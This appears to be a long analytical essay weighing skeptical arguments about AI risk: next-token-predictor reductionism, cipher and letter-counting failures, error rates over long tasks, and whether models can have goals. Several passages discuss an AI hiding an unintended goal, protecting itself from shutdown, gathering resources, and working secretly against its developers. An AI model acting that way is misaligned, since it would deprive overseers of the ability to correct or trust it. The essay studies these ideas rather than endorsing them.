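A reductionist who says that a model is just a next-token predictor could also say that it is just a number cruncher and has nothing to do with words, since it predicts tokens using linear algebra. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, use this point against the word "just". They argue that nobody describes a model as only a number cruncher because developers adjusted the numbers according to how well the model predicted words. But developers then adjust the model according to how well it answers questions or gives advice, so by the same reasoning nobody should describe it as only a token predictor.

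Language models have been compared with two household products, Play-Doh and WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have changed the basic product very little to suit them, so it remains "just a water displacer". On this view, language models resemble Play-Doh because their makers have reworked them for their new uses.

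This is a reasonable account of what a thing is for, but a poor guide to what it can do. The philosophers themselves say that WD-40 is good at lubricating, so being "just a water displacer" evidently doesn't rule out lubrication. The purely pretrained model that Yue and colleagues tested would be just a next-token predictor by the same standard, and it still solved competition problems. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber therefore concede too much when they write that it would be hard to see why AI systems might pose an existential threat if they were just next-token predictors. Even if that label were correct, the threat would still depend on what the systems can do.

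Their second argument is that "it predicts the next token" cannot explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so an explanation of the difference has to mention what each has learned about how words and sentences go together.

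They find a parallel in the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. Biologists came to need more than this view, because genes work only as parts of genomes and organisms, and organisms are what live, die and reproduce. The biology is only an analogy, and the baseball example makes the same point without it.

### Explaining an ability away

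Some skeptics go beyond redescribing a model and argue that once people know how it produced an impressive answer, they no longer need to credit it with an ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two conditions for such a debunking argument. The deflating explanation must be incompatible with the one it is supposed to replace, and it must be the better explanation.

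The first condition often fails. A person reaches for a glass because she is thirsty and also because certain neurons fired, and few people think they must choose between these explanations. The same problem arises when a model's behavior is explained by its training. "Next-token prediction on broad data" covers a huge variety of tasks, including some that call for reasoning. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. A model may fail to learn logic from such exercises, but that failure doesn't follow from the description of its training.

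The deflating explanation usually does worse on the second condition, because it predicts nothing. Matrix multiplication accounts for a model's right answer, but would have accounted equally well for a wrong one. A skeptic might reply that the deflationary view predicts that models will make mistakes when someone slightly rewords a familiar problem. Grzankowski and Keeling's paper argues that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A next-token predictor could match such patterns, or it could have learned the general method for solving the problem.

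The paper is about whether language models have minds, and it accepts that debunking sometimes works on that question. If a model says it is in pain, the many human reports of pain in its training text may fully explain the claim. Practical abilities are harder to debunk because people care about the output. If a model writes a program that breaks into a server, the break-in is real regardless of where the model's tokens came from. An account of their origin could still show that the model copied the program and would fail against a different server, but a test can check that.

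The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had mocked the same habit in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, given while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. He calls it the religion of "Justaism". On this view, GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator, "justa" gigantic autocomplete, so AI taking over from humanity must be "justa" science-fiction fantasy. When a commenter on his blog claimed that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that it will then only seem to change civilization. He regards whether AI will surpass or endanger people as logically separate from whether it truly thinks.

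The joke is fair to people who leave out line 2, but some skeptics supply one. In the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They were inferring what a model can't do from how it was trained. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that a model might learn to represent what people want and believe, especially when developers train it on human preferences, and that nobody has shown which kind of history understanding requires. This dispute is about meaning, and a model that produced a working exploit would worry a security team whether or not it understood the text.

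### What shaped a system and what it does

The comments under Piper's article also drew a reply from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose answer is Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He thinks the phrase confuses several levels, which he lays out side by side for people and AI systems:

| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | Evolution, which favored survival and reproduction | Companies that want a profitable product |
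| How the learning works | Largely by predicting the next sensation | Largely by predicting the next token |
| What the learning built | Knowledge and methods, such as carrying the one | Probably also a model of the world, with methods for using it |
| How the result is encoded | Odd geometric patterns of activity in neurons | Odd geometric patterns of numbers |

Evolution built the human brain by rewarding survival and reproduction, but a student solving an equation isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy. It would be a mistake to say that people can't really do mathematics because they are "just survival-and-reproduction machines". Alexander says people make the same mistake about AI when they treat a model's training objective as a description of what it does when it answers a question. He admits that his comparison is slightly off, because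 evolution corresponds to the company, not to the prediction task.

The line-break study described above supports his main point, because one can only describe the mechanism properly by saying that it counts characters. His third row is more speculative, because a single mechanism for line breaks is much narrower than a general model of the world, and he himself says only "probably".

Alexander also grants that people and models will have different strengths and weaknesses depending on what shaped them. A skeptic could argue from this that it may be possible to predict what a system will do badly from how it was trained.

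### Deriving a limit from a description

Some low-level descriptions imply specific weaknesses. A chess program that looks only one move ahead will miss traps that take more moves to play out. The human eye has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves it, so it must have a blind spot there. Calling a system "only arithmetic" or "only cells" implies no such weakness. To show that a system is limited, an "only" claim should let someone derive a particular weakness, preferably before observing it.

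"It writes one token at a time" fails this test, although many people find it persuasive. A comment under *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The left side is the probability of a whole text. The right side multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The two are always equal, so for any way of composing whole texts, including a great novelist's, there is a token-by-token procedure that produces the same texts with the same frequencies. A real network may be unable to compute the right probabilities, but that would be a limit of the network, not of generating text one token at a time.

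A much better attempt starts from the training task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system built to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, however strange it sounds. But one can describe the model's problem as finding the output that maximizes

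$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

The first term on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. Suppose a model scores the message as fitting the correct answer 90 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common. The odds then favor the wrong answer by about 11 to 1. If further training raises the 90 to 9,000, they favor the correct answer by 9 to 1. Commonness stops mattering only if the model assigns a probability of exactly zero to the message given the wrong answer, which networks rarely do.

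McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the text less likely still. They also compared common versions of a task with rare ones of similar difficulty. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
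| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13. The original sentence was about something not planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Trouble with spelling doesn't explain these errors, because both models spelled over 99% of 1,000 test words correctly.

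This is the skeptic's best case, because McCoy and colleagues used the description to predict the failures. But it is too narrow to establish premise 2. They say their claim is "X is harder than Y", not that language models can't do X, and they deliberately used plain prompts even though better ones were known to raise the scores.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. On several rare tasks, o1 was nearly as accurate as on the common versions. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens.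 The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The weakness was much smaller but still present, roughly as the arithmetic above would suggest.

Later evidence is patchier. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that on natural-text items with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at most 36% exactly right and three smaller open models got none. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) shows that better instructions help most on uncommon shifts, which implies that those had more room for improvement, but the models it tested were already old. In April 2026, Invent with Python reported that current chatbots could read a message shifted by 13 and answer it. McCoy and colleagues would have expected this, because 13 is the most common shift.

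A more impressive claim came in September, when *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), drew attention to a solution by one of Anthropic's recent models. A reader then cited an unsourced Wikipedia passage that says the original 1653 book doesn't contain the cipher, while the solution seems to rest on an 1834 edition. Until someone resolves this, the case is weak evidence.

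Stronger models had similar weaknesses. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on long tasks with exactly one correct output. Accuracy stayed high for short outputs but fell sharply beyond a certain length. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on small artificial languages generated at random. GPT-5 was worse at continuing a sequence than a 4-gram model, which really is autocomplete: it guesses each symbol from the three before it.

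A skeptic could use this to argue against catastrophic risk. A description of a truly new weapon or method of attack is unlikely text almost by definition, so models should be least reliable where a would-be mass murderer most needs them. I think this is a much better argument than "it only predicts words", and it gives some reason to expect errors. But it is an argument about where errors will be concentrated, not how many there will be, and training can cut the number sharply, as it did with o1.

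The argument also applies only to the model itself, not to an agent that can use tools. The study of long outputs disabled tools such as code execution. An agent with those tools could write a few lines of code to undo any shift, however odd the message. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest running code as a possible way around the problem.

### Whether people are next-word predictors too

Stuart Russell answers the autocomplete charge by saying that humans are also just next-word predictors when they speak. This may be a counterexample: if the description fits people, and people can do dangerous things, then the description doesn't rule out danger. Or it may be a theory of speech, on which talking is nothing more than predicting words. The Prospect essay takes it as a theory and objects that it misdescribes people. It also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who warns that AI "threatens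 us from within our humanity" by inviting people to see themselves as machines. People who see themselves this way will come to look like faulty machines, and the obvious response to a faulty machine is to replace it with a better one.

Cognitive scientists would be less surprised by talk of prediction than the essayist suggests. McNeil (2023) interviewed Gina Kuperberg, who studies language comprehension at Tufts University, and explains that people unconsciously predict the next word as they listen or read. Russell, however, was talking about speaking. Kuperberg adds that a listener builds up meaning from the words as they arrive, and the article calls brains and language models "fundamentally different". A commenter at Astral Codex Ten makes a related objection to Alexander, that people also have motives for what they say and evaluate it as they go. The evidence therefore supports prediction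 as one part of how people handle language, but it doesn't support Russell's "just".

Alexander goes further than his argument requires when he calls the brain's prediction of sensations a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction, and says that people are predictors on any level where AI is. That is a substantial claim about neuroscience, and it could be false without helping the skeptic, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing chess the way he did. One can agree with Vallor that the comparison degrades people, and with Kuperberg that brains work differently, and still deny that "it predicts tokens" shows what a model can't do.

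### From "not ruled out" to "able"

People who reject the "only" argument sometimes make the opposite error and treat prediction as proof of ability. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the claim of ability with an argument. Its example is a medical report in which a patient becomes confused and starts to tremble, and the text stops just before the word describing the patient's blood ammonia level. To choose well between "elevated" and "normal", a model has to predict what happened inside the patient and not just how doctors write.

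The example shows why medical knowledge would lower a model's loss, but not that a model acquires that knowledge in training. A model might also get this case right by associating "confusion" and "tremors" with "elevated". Telling the two apart would require testing the model on cases where that association gives the wrong answer.

In the talk where he ridicules Justaism, Aaronson also lists as a serious possibility that progress in language models will fizzle out, leaving the world with "better and better GPT-4's" that nobody turns into stable autonomous agents. These positions are consistent, because rejecting the "only" argument against a system's having an ability gives no reason to believe that the system has it.

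## Failures on trivial tasks as evidence

If a description such as "next-token predictor" can't settle what a system can do, people have to judge it by its behavior. Most of them have seen only a few famous blunders. Many skeptics conclude from these that a machine that can't count the letters in "strawberry" is not going to kill anyone.

### Five failures that spread

In 2024, most chatbots answered "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenization. Before a language model receives any text, a program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model gets three numbers and no letters, so to answer correctly it must have learned that the first token contains one r, the second none and the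 third two. Adding capitals, brackets or a leading space produces other tokens, and the paper lists variants that use 22 different tokens in total.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle learn this, since the list of tokens is finite and it could store a letter count for each one and add them up. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble comes from tokens. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that even a perfect counter would go wrong at the first token if it didn't know what letters were in "str". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) rejected tokens as the explanation after finding no way of breaking words into single characters that helped every model. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models recognize the letters but lose count when a letter repeats,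 and *CharBench* (2025) found that the number of occurrences matters more than the tokens. Models probably have trouble with both tokens and counting. When Rabe and colleagues built spelling information into a small model's tokens, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it still got most of the words wrong.

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes an easy remedy in which the chatbot lists the letters before counting them. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, did something similar unprompted and took about 22 seconds. According to Rabe and colleagues, many models could answer the original question correctly by January 2026, but recent ones still failed on small variants.

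Chatbots also answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokenization too, since "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", and 11 is larger than 9. (In software version numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9.) After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Quartz reported that it was getting "5.9 = x + 5.11" wrong. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right, as one would expect if the unequal number of digits was the problem. Accuracy now varies a good deal between models. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparing numbers written in different notations. GPT-4.1 got over 92% right, while the best of several small open models got 70%.

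In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, advised people whose cheese was sliding off their pizza to mix glue into the sauce. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. The same feature recommended eating rocks, based on a satirical article from The Onion. The cause here was different, because the software had found real web pages but didn't recognize them as jokes. Google then cut back the use of satire and forum posts in the summaries, which kept out the known jokes but didn't show that the software could recognize a new one.

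Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that GPT-5 would be "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as Keegan (2025) recalls in *GPT-5*. When it launched, The Register, quoted in Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), asked it for a map of the United States. The states had the right shapes but names such as "Onegon". A model can write "Oregon" as text by picking a token or two, but in a picture it has to draw every letter. In August 2026, after a Kentucky school gave its students a map with a state called "Vitoiis", Gizmodo's *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026) asked four chatbots for a US map. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate ones, but Gemini put "Nontana" next to Montana. The test was informal, and a US government map of Africa from about the same time, discussed in Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), had countries in the wrong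 places and a watermark from OpenAI's tools.

The best-known failure of 2026 involves a question about a car wash. A Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four said walk, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found the same preference in six of seven models whose weights anyone can download. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward "drive", so the models seem to base their answers on the short distance instead of the purpose of the trip.

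Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions of this kind, for example about carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and 8.8% for the weakest model. For four of the models, they then took cases in which the model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked it about the same fact out of context. Each model got over 90% of these right, so it mostly had the knowledge but failed to act on it. Wu and colleagues selected questions that had made a model fail, so the scores don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The two leading models date from April 2026, and later ones may do better.

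### What one error shows about another ability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, such as finding serious security flaws in software by itself. Then the system miscounts the r's in "strawberry". Say that a system with the dangerous ability would make this error half the time, and a system without it 60% of the time, because weaker systems do slightly worse at most things. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

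$$\frac{0.10\times 0.5}{0.10\times 0.5+0.90\times 0.6}=\frac{0.05}{0.59}\approx 8.5\%$$

The estimate hardly changes, because the error is nearly as common in dangerous systems as in harmless ones. The error would be strong evidence only if dangerous systems almost never made it. If they made it 5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 0.9%.

Which figure is closer depends on why the error happens. A model's trouble with the letters inside a token has little to do with its ability to find a flaw in a program. The car wash error is more relevant, because an attack also has unstated prerequisites, and a planner who overlooks them will fail. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models that reason best in general also avoided the most traps. Using these results, a skeptic could assume that a dangerous system fails as often as Claude Opus 4.7 (45.2%) and a harmless one as often as the weakest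 model (91.2%). The estimated chance that a system can do serious damage would then drop from 10% to about 5%, which few people would ignore.

Hundreds of silly errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be, because many of them are related. GPT-5 also miscounted the b's in "blueberry", but anyone who knew about "strawberry" could have guessed that it might. Ten independent errors, each with the same odds as the strawberry example, would lower the estimate from 10% to 1.8%, but related errors would lower it less. A fair calculation would also include the system's successes, and a single demonstration that it can find serious flaws would outweigh any number of miscounted letters.

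### Which errors people see

Social media also favors embarrassing errors. If a model gets one easy question in 100 wrong and 10,000 people try to trip it up, about 100 of them will get a screenshot. If its successor makes a tenth as many errors, about ten still will, and one is enough for a viral post. Embarrassing screenshots will therefore turn up for good and bad models alike, so their existence is almost no evidence of a model's quality. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says that engineers who meet a new technology want to break it and see what happens. Successes spread less easily because they don't make funny pictures. GPT-5, for example, was best at turning an idea into a website or an app, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

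A count that includes the passes is more useful because it gives a rate. In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks (2026) put the question to 20 configurations of nine AI systems on a single day in March. Six passed, six gave the right answer at too much length and eight failed. One of the failures began with "Drive" but ended by recommending walking. This was one person's test of one question.

Language models can fail at trivial tasks and still succeed at difficult ones. Keegan describes launch demonstrations in which GPT-5 diagnosed and fixed complex errors in code, and users were posting its blueberry answer the same day. In July 2026, the month Wu and colleagues published their scores, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Inferring general incompetence from silly errors comes naturally because it works fairly well for people. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably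 can't debug a program either.

In Platformer, Casey Newton accused skeptics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities". Neither a system's worst performance nor its best is a reliable guide to danger, which depends on how well the system does the dangerous task itself. Because AI's abilities are uneven, success at one task is also weak grounds for alarm about another. James Landay of Stanford, interviewed in Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, points out that a machine can test whether code works but many people's jobs aren't structured that way, so skill at coding doesn't show that AI will do equally well in other professions.

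### Free and paid products

People who report a failure often can't say which model made it. GPT-5, for example, was several models. Zvi (2025), in *AI #129*, describes a basic version, a "Thinking" version for subscribers at $20 a month and a "Pro" version at $200. Software chose which version handled each question, and Altman said it had broken for part of a day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". This may be why VentureBeat found users reporting errors on simple problems that OpenAI's earlier models had solved. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5's answer to "10.9 = x + 10.11" in Microsoft's office software depended on the mode, with one mode answering −0.21 instead of 0.79.

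Chris Hay of IBM says the models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, which means they answer without first writing out their reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, given how the leading models did on Wu and colleagues' harder questions. The instructions around a question can matter just as much. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "drive" in 100 of 100 trials with one structured-reasoning prompt. When the same prompt was placed inside a longer commercial one, it answered correctly in only 0% to 30% of trials.

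Most people use the weaker products. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in June 2025 that only 3% of AI users paid for a subscription. Eadicicco reports that paying users get access to agents and quotes Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks it "misguided" to judge AI by its free services. Landay sees little difference between free and paid versions, because companies keep moving advanced features into the free ones. Even if he is right about most uses, a person's experience with a free chatbot is weak evidence about the best system available, and an attacker can afford a $20 monthly subscription.

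### Fixing the example and fixing the class

Gary Marcus has a better argument than the screenshots. Newton's essay recounts that Marcus had published problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and that GPT-4 later got them all right. Scott Alexander had described this cycle in 2022, in which critics find a task that supposedly takes true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics find another. Marcus answered that newer models had probably seen his published examples in training. He argued that a developer can train a system not to make a particular error without making it smart enough to avoid errors of that general kind. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed weaknesses of GPT-3 that included causality and physical and psychological reasoning. At the end of 2024 he wrote that none of them had been "remotely robustly solved".

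Much of what has happened since supports him. After models learned to count the letters in "strawberry", GPT-5 miscounted those in "blueberry". Danilevsky says the original car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and "it's been learned", yet Wu and colleagues wrote more than a thousand similar questions, and every model they tested made mistakes on them. But a class of errors can also become less common without disappearing, as mistakes on shift ciphers did between GPT-4 and o1. Wu and colleagues also found that adding a single instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on.

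Marcus can fairly say that none of this is a robust solution. Robustness is the right standard for a system that people must rely on, such as a medical adviser. Whether a dangerous system would have to meet that standard depends on how its errors accumulate.

### Long chains and repeated attempts

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors will get through 100 steps only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$), and through 1,000 almost never. This is a serious reason to doubt dangers that depend on a long, unbroken run of correct actions, and it is one reason researchers track time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete.

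An agent that catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors does much better. Its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Current models are also uneven at correcting their errors. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the trap but still complied with the request on 44% of Wu and colleagues' questions.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed even with a system that usually fails. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A system that fails 95% of the time would probably seem useless to anyone watching a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

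This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that failures don't alert the defenders, and that the attacker can recognize a success. If a method always works on 5% of targets and never on the rest, trying it 50 times on one target still gives only a 5% chance of success, although trying it once on each of 50 targets gives 92%. If each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of detection that ends the whole campaign, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 34%.

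Searching for flaws in software meets these conditions unusually well. An attacker can copy the program onto a private machine, use a model to generate thousands of attacks, and keep whatever works. Each failed attempt takes seconds and alerts nobody. Scams and propaganda are similar, since the sender needs only a few of the many recipients to believe them.

Making and spreading a biological weapon is closer to the long chain, because it takes many physical steps and a failed one can waste weeks and scarce materials. A novice may not be able to tell which step went wrong. An expert can ask a model the same question many times and throw away the bad answers, so the model's unreliability protects the public less from experts than from novices.

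Attackers targeting a power grid can try many ways into its network, but once inside they must do lasting damage before the operators respond, to equipment they may never have been able to practice on. An AI system working secretly against its developers would also have to get through many steps, and one blunder as silly as the car wash answer could expose it. But if the developers treated each exposed attempt as an ordinary bug and carried on, the system would in effect get to try again.

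Neither calculation applies to Nolan Higdon's worry about unintelligent systems in charge of important decisions, because there the errors themselves are the danger. A system that is right 99.9% of the time gets about 1,000 of every million decisions wrong, so someone who learns that it also tells people to walk to the car wash has reason to worry more.

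## Whether danger requires a mind or goals

A machine can kill people by mistake without wanting anything, but Premise 3 concerns stories in which an AI turns against people. Many skeptics think these stories fail because software has no wishes. This objection doesn't depend on how capable the software is, so a person could accept every success that AI companies report and still raise it.

### Seymour's argument

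The writer Richard Seymour develops the objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a response to Coxon and Hubinger. He argues against a theory that he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that an AI can become very capable whatever its goals are, and that training may leave it with a goal its designers never intended. Such an AI would have reason to keep itself running, protect the goal from changes, improve its own abilities and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to hide the goal until nobody could stop it.

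Seymour thinks the theory misuses the word "goal". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A language model is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it. It has no inner life and does not actively persist over time.
2. When researchers say that it has a goal, they are describing a regularity in its output, which comes from the way engineers built it.
3. A regularity that observers describe in this way is "not a real cause", so it cannot generate further goals.
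4. The extinction story needs goals that do generate further goals.

He concludes that the story treats goals that observers ascribe to a language model as if they had real causal powers. Such a model, he writes, has no more internal goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. He does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying, and says they probably believe what they say.

A column at TechCentral.ie argues more bluntly that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". The columnist thinks AI could contribute to the end of humanity through autonomous weapons or by making terrible weapons easier to design, but regards these as problems with humans.

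### Four things that "wanting" can mean

Both writers run together several properties that can come apart:

- Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain.
- Understanding is knowing what words refer to and how the things they refer to work.
- Felt desire is wanting as an experience, such as hunger or a wish for revenge.
- Goal-directed behavior is steering toward an outcome and adjusting when something gets in the way.

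Researchers can test for goal-directed behavior by blocking a system's route to an outcome and seeing whether it reaches the same outcome another way. This test doesn't require settling the other three.

Grzankowski and colleagues make a related distinction between mental states that require a lot of a system and those that require little. On one account they discuss, a desire is just an internal state that represents an outcome and has the right effects on behavior. They think it can be legitimate to say that a language model has desires in this thin sense, if the speaker makes the sense clear. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they admit that this account of desire could be false.

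Something can cause great harm with few of the properties on this list. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people, though it had no mind and no virus particle steered around obstacles. Natural selection favored the strains that spread, which was enough to produce a pandemic.

A thermostat does steer, if only slightly. If someone opens a window in winter, it keeps the heating on longer to hold the room at 20 degrees, but it cannot close the window. Seymour is right that it feels nothing, and his example also shows that goal-directed behavior comes in degrees and needs no inner life. A thermostat is harmless mainly because it can overcome so few obstacles.

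A chess engine can get around many obstacles to winning. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, and it can capture her queen whether or not it really wants to. But an ordinary chess engine doesn't try to stop its opponent from unplugging it, because it represents only the game and can only choose moves. This is a point in the skeptic's favor. Skill at pursuing a goal leads to self-protection only if the system represents a world in which somebody can switch it off, and can act in that world.

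Brown argues in *Screaming in a windowless van* that language models differ from game-playing programs. He cites a blogger called Sam, who thinks a game program trained by reinforcement learning has something like internal motivation, because trial and error shapes it toward winning. Sam says such training stabilizes only in small, closed worlds such as video games. But developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so Brown's contrast is weaker than it was when those models were trained only to predict text.

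A program with a narrow purpose can do serious damage. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. The program had no intention of harming anyone, and it was not pursuing the outcome its owners wanted.

The kinds of harm that people fear from AI therefore require different things:

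| Kind of harm | Consciousness or felt desire | Understanding | Goal-directed behavior by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreliable system makes important decisions | No | No, and a lack of it adds to the danger | No |
| A person uses AI to carry out an attack | No | Enough to give help that works | No, since the person supplies the goal |
| An agent breaks into other systems to finish its task | No | Enough to find and use weaknesses | Yes, for hours or days |
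| AI systems take control from people | No | A great deal | Yes, for a long time and against resistance |

Most people who expect the worst from AI have long argued that a machine could kill everyone without malice, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Their usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which keeps making them until it has used up everything people need. The example may be far-fetched, but pointing out that the machine bears nobody ill will doesn't refute it.

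### Whether a fixed function can pursue anything

Seymour's better point is that if a machine's only "goal" is a pattern an observer sees, that goal cannot cause the machine to do anything.

His first step is accurate in one respect, because a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. An agent's behavior can still change from one moment to the next. Leaving aside the random choice of tokens, one can write the tool loop described earlier as

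$$a_t = f(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $f$ is the fixed model, $h_t$ is the text it has received by step $t$, $a_t$ is its next action and $o_t$ is the result. The function never changes, but if the model's first attempt to open a file fails, the record of that failure becomes part of the input, and the function can return a different action. The text can also carry a purpose from one step to the next, and saved notes can carry it between uses even if the model itself retains nothing.

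The third step is true of ascriptions. Saying that a thermostat "wants" 20 degrees does not heat the room. But the remark roughly describes what the thermostat's setting does, and that setting helps to heat the room. So researchers have to find out whether a model contains anything comparable to the setting.

In at least one small case, a model's apparent aim helped cause its behavior. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the pattern that stood for "rabbit" in the rhyming experiment described earlier, the model wrote a different line. The pattern represented a word the model had not yet reached, and it influenced the words leading up to it. This refutes the general claim that a model's apparent aims can only be descriptions of its behavior, though a plan that lasts for one line of verse is not evidence of a secret ambition.

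Seymour lets researchers call the loss function a "goal" as shorthand. But Bostrom is worried about whatever training has left in the model, not the loss function.

A system can also acquire further goals without having a will. A navigation app planning a route to a hospital across a river will direct the driver to a bridge first, because crossing it is part of reaching the hospital. Nobody has to program the app to prefer bridges. Whether an AI would come to protect itself in the same way depends on its task, its abilities and what it represents about the world. Seymour rules out that possibility too early.

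### What the intentional stance does for the argument

Seymour explains why researchers talk about goals by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance toward something means predicting its behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Taking the design stance means predicting its behavior from what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio (2026) applies both stances to language models in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*.

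The intentional stance helps Seymour's case because it requires so little of the system it is applied to. It works on a chess engine, so its success with a language model is no evidence that the model has feelings. Anyone who argues from "it helps to say the model wants X" to "there is somebody in there who wants X" makes the mistake Seymour objects to.

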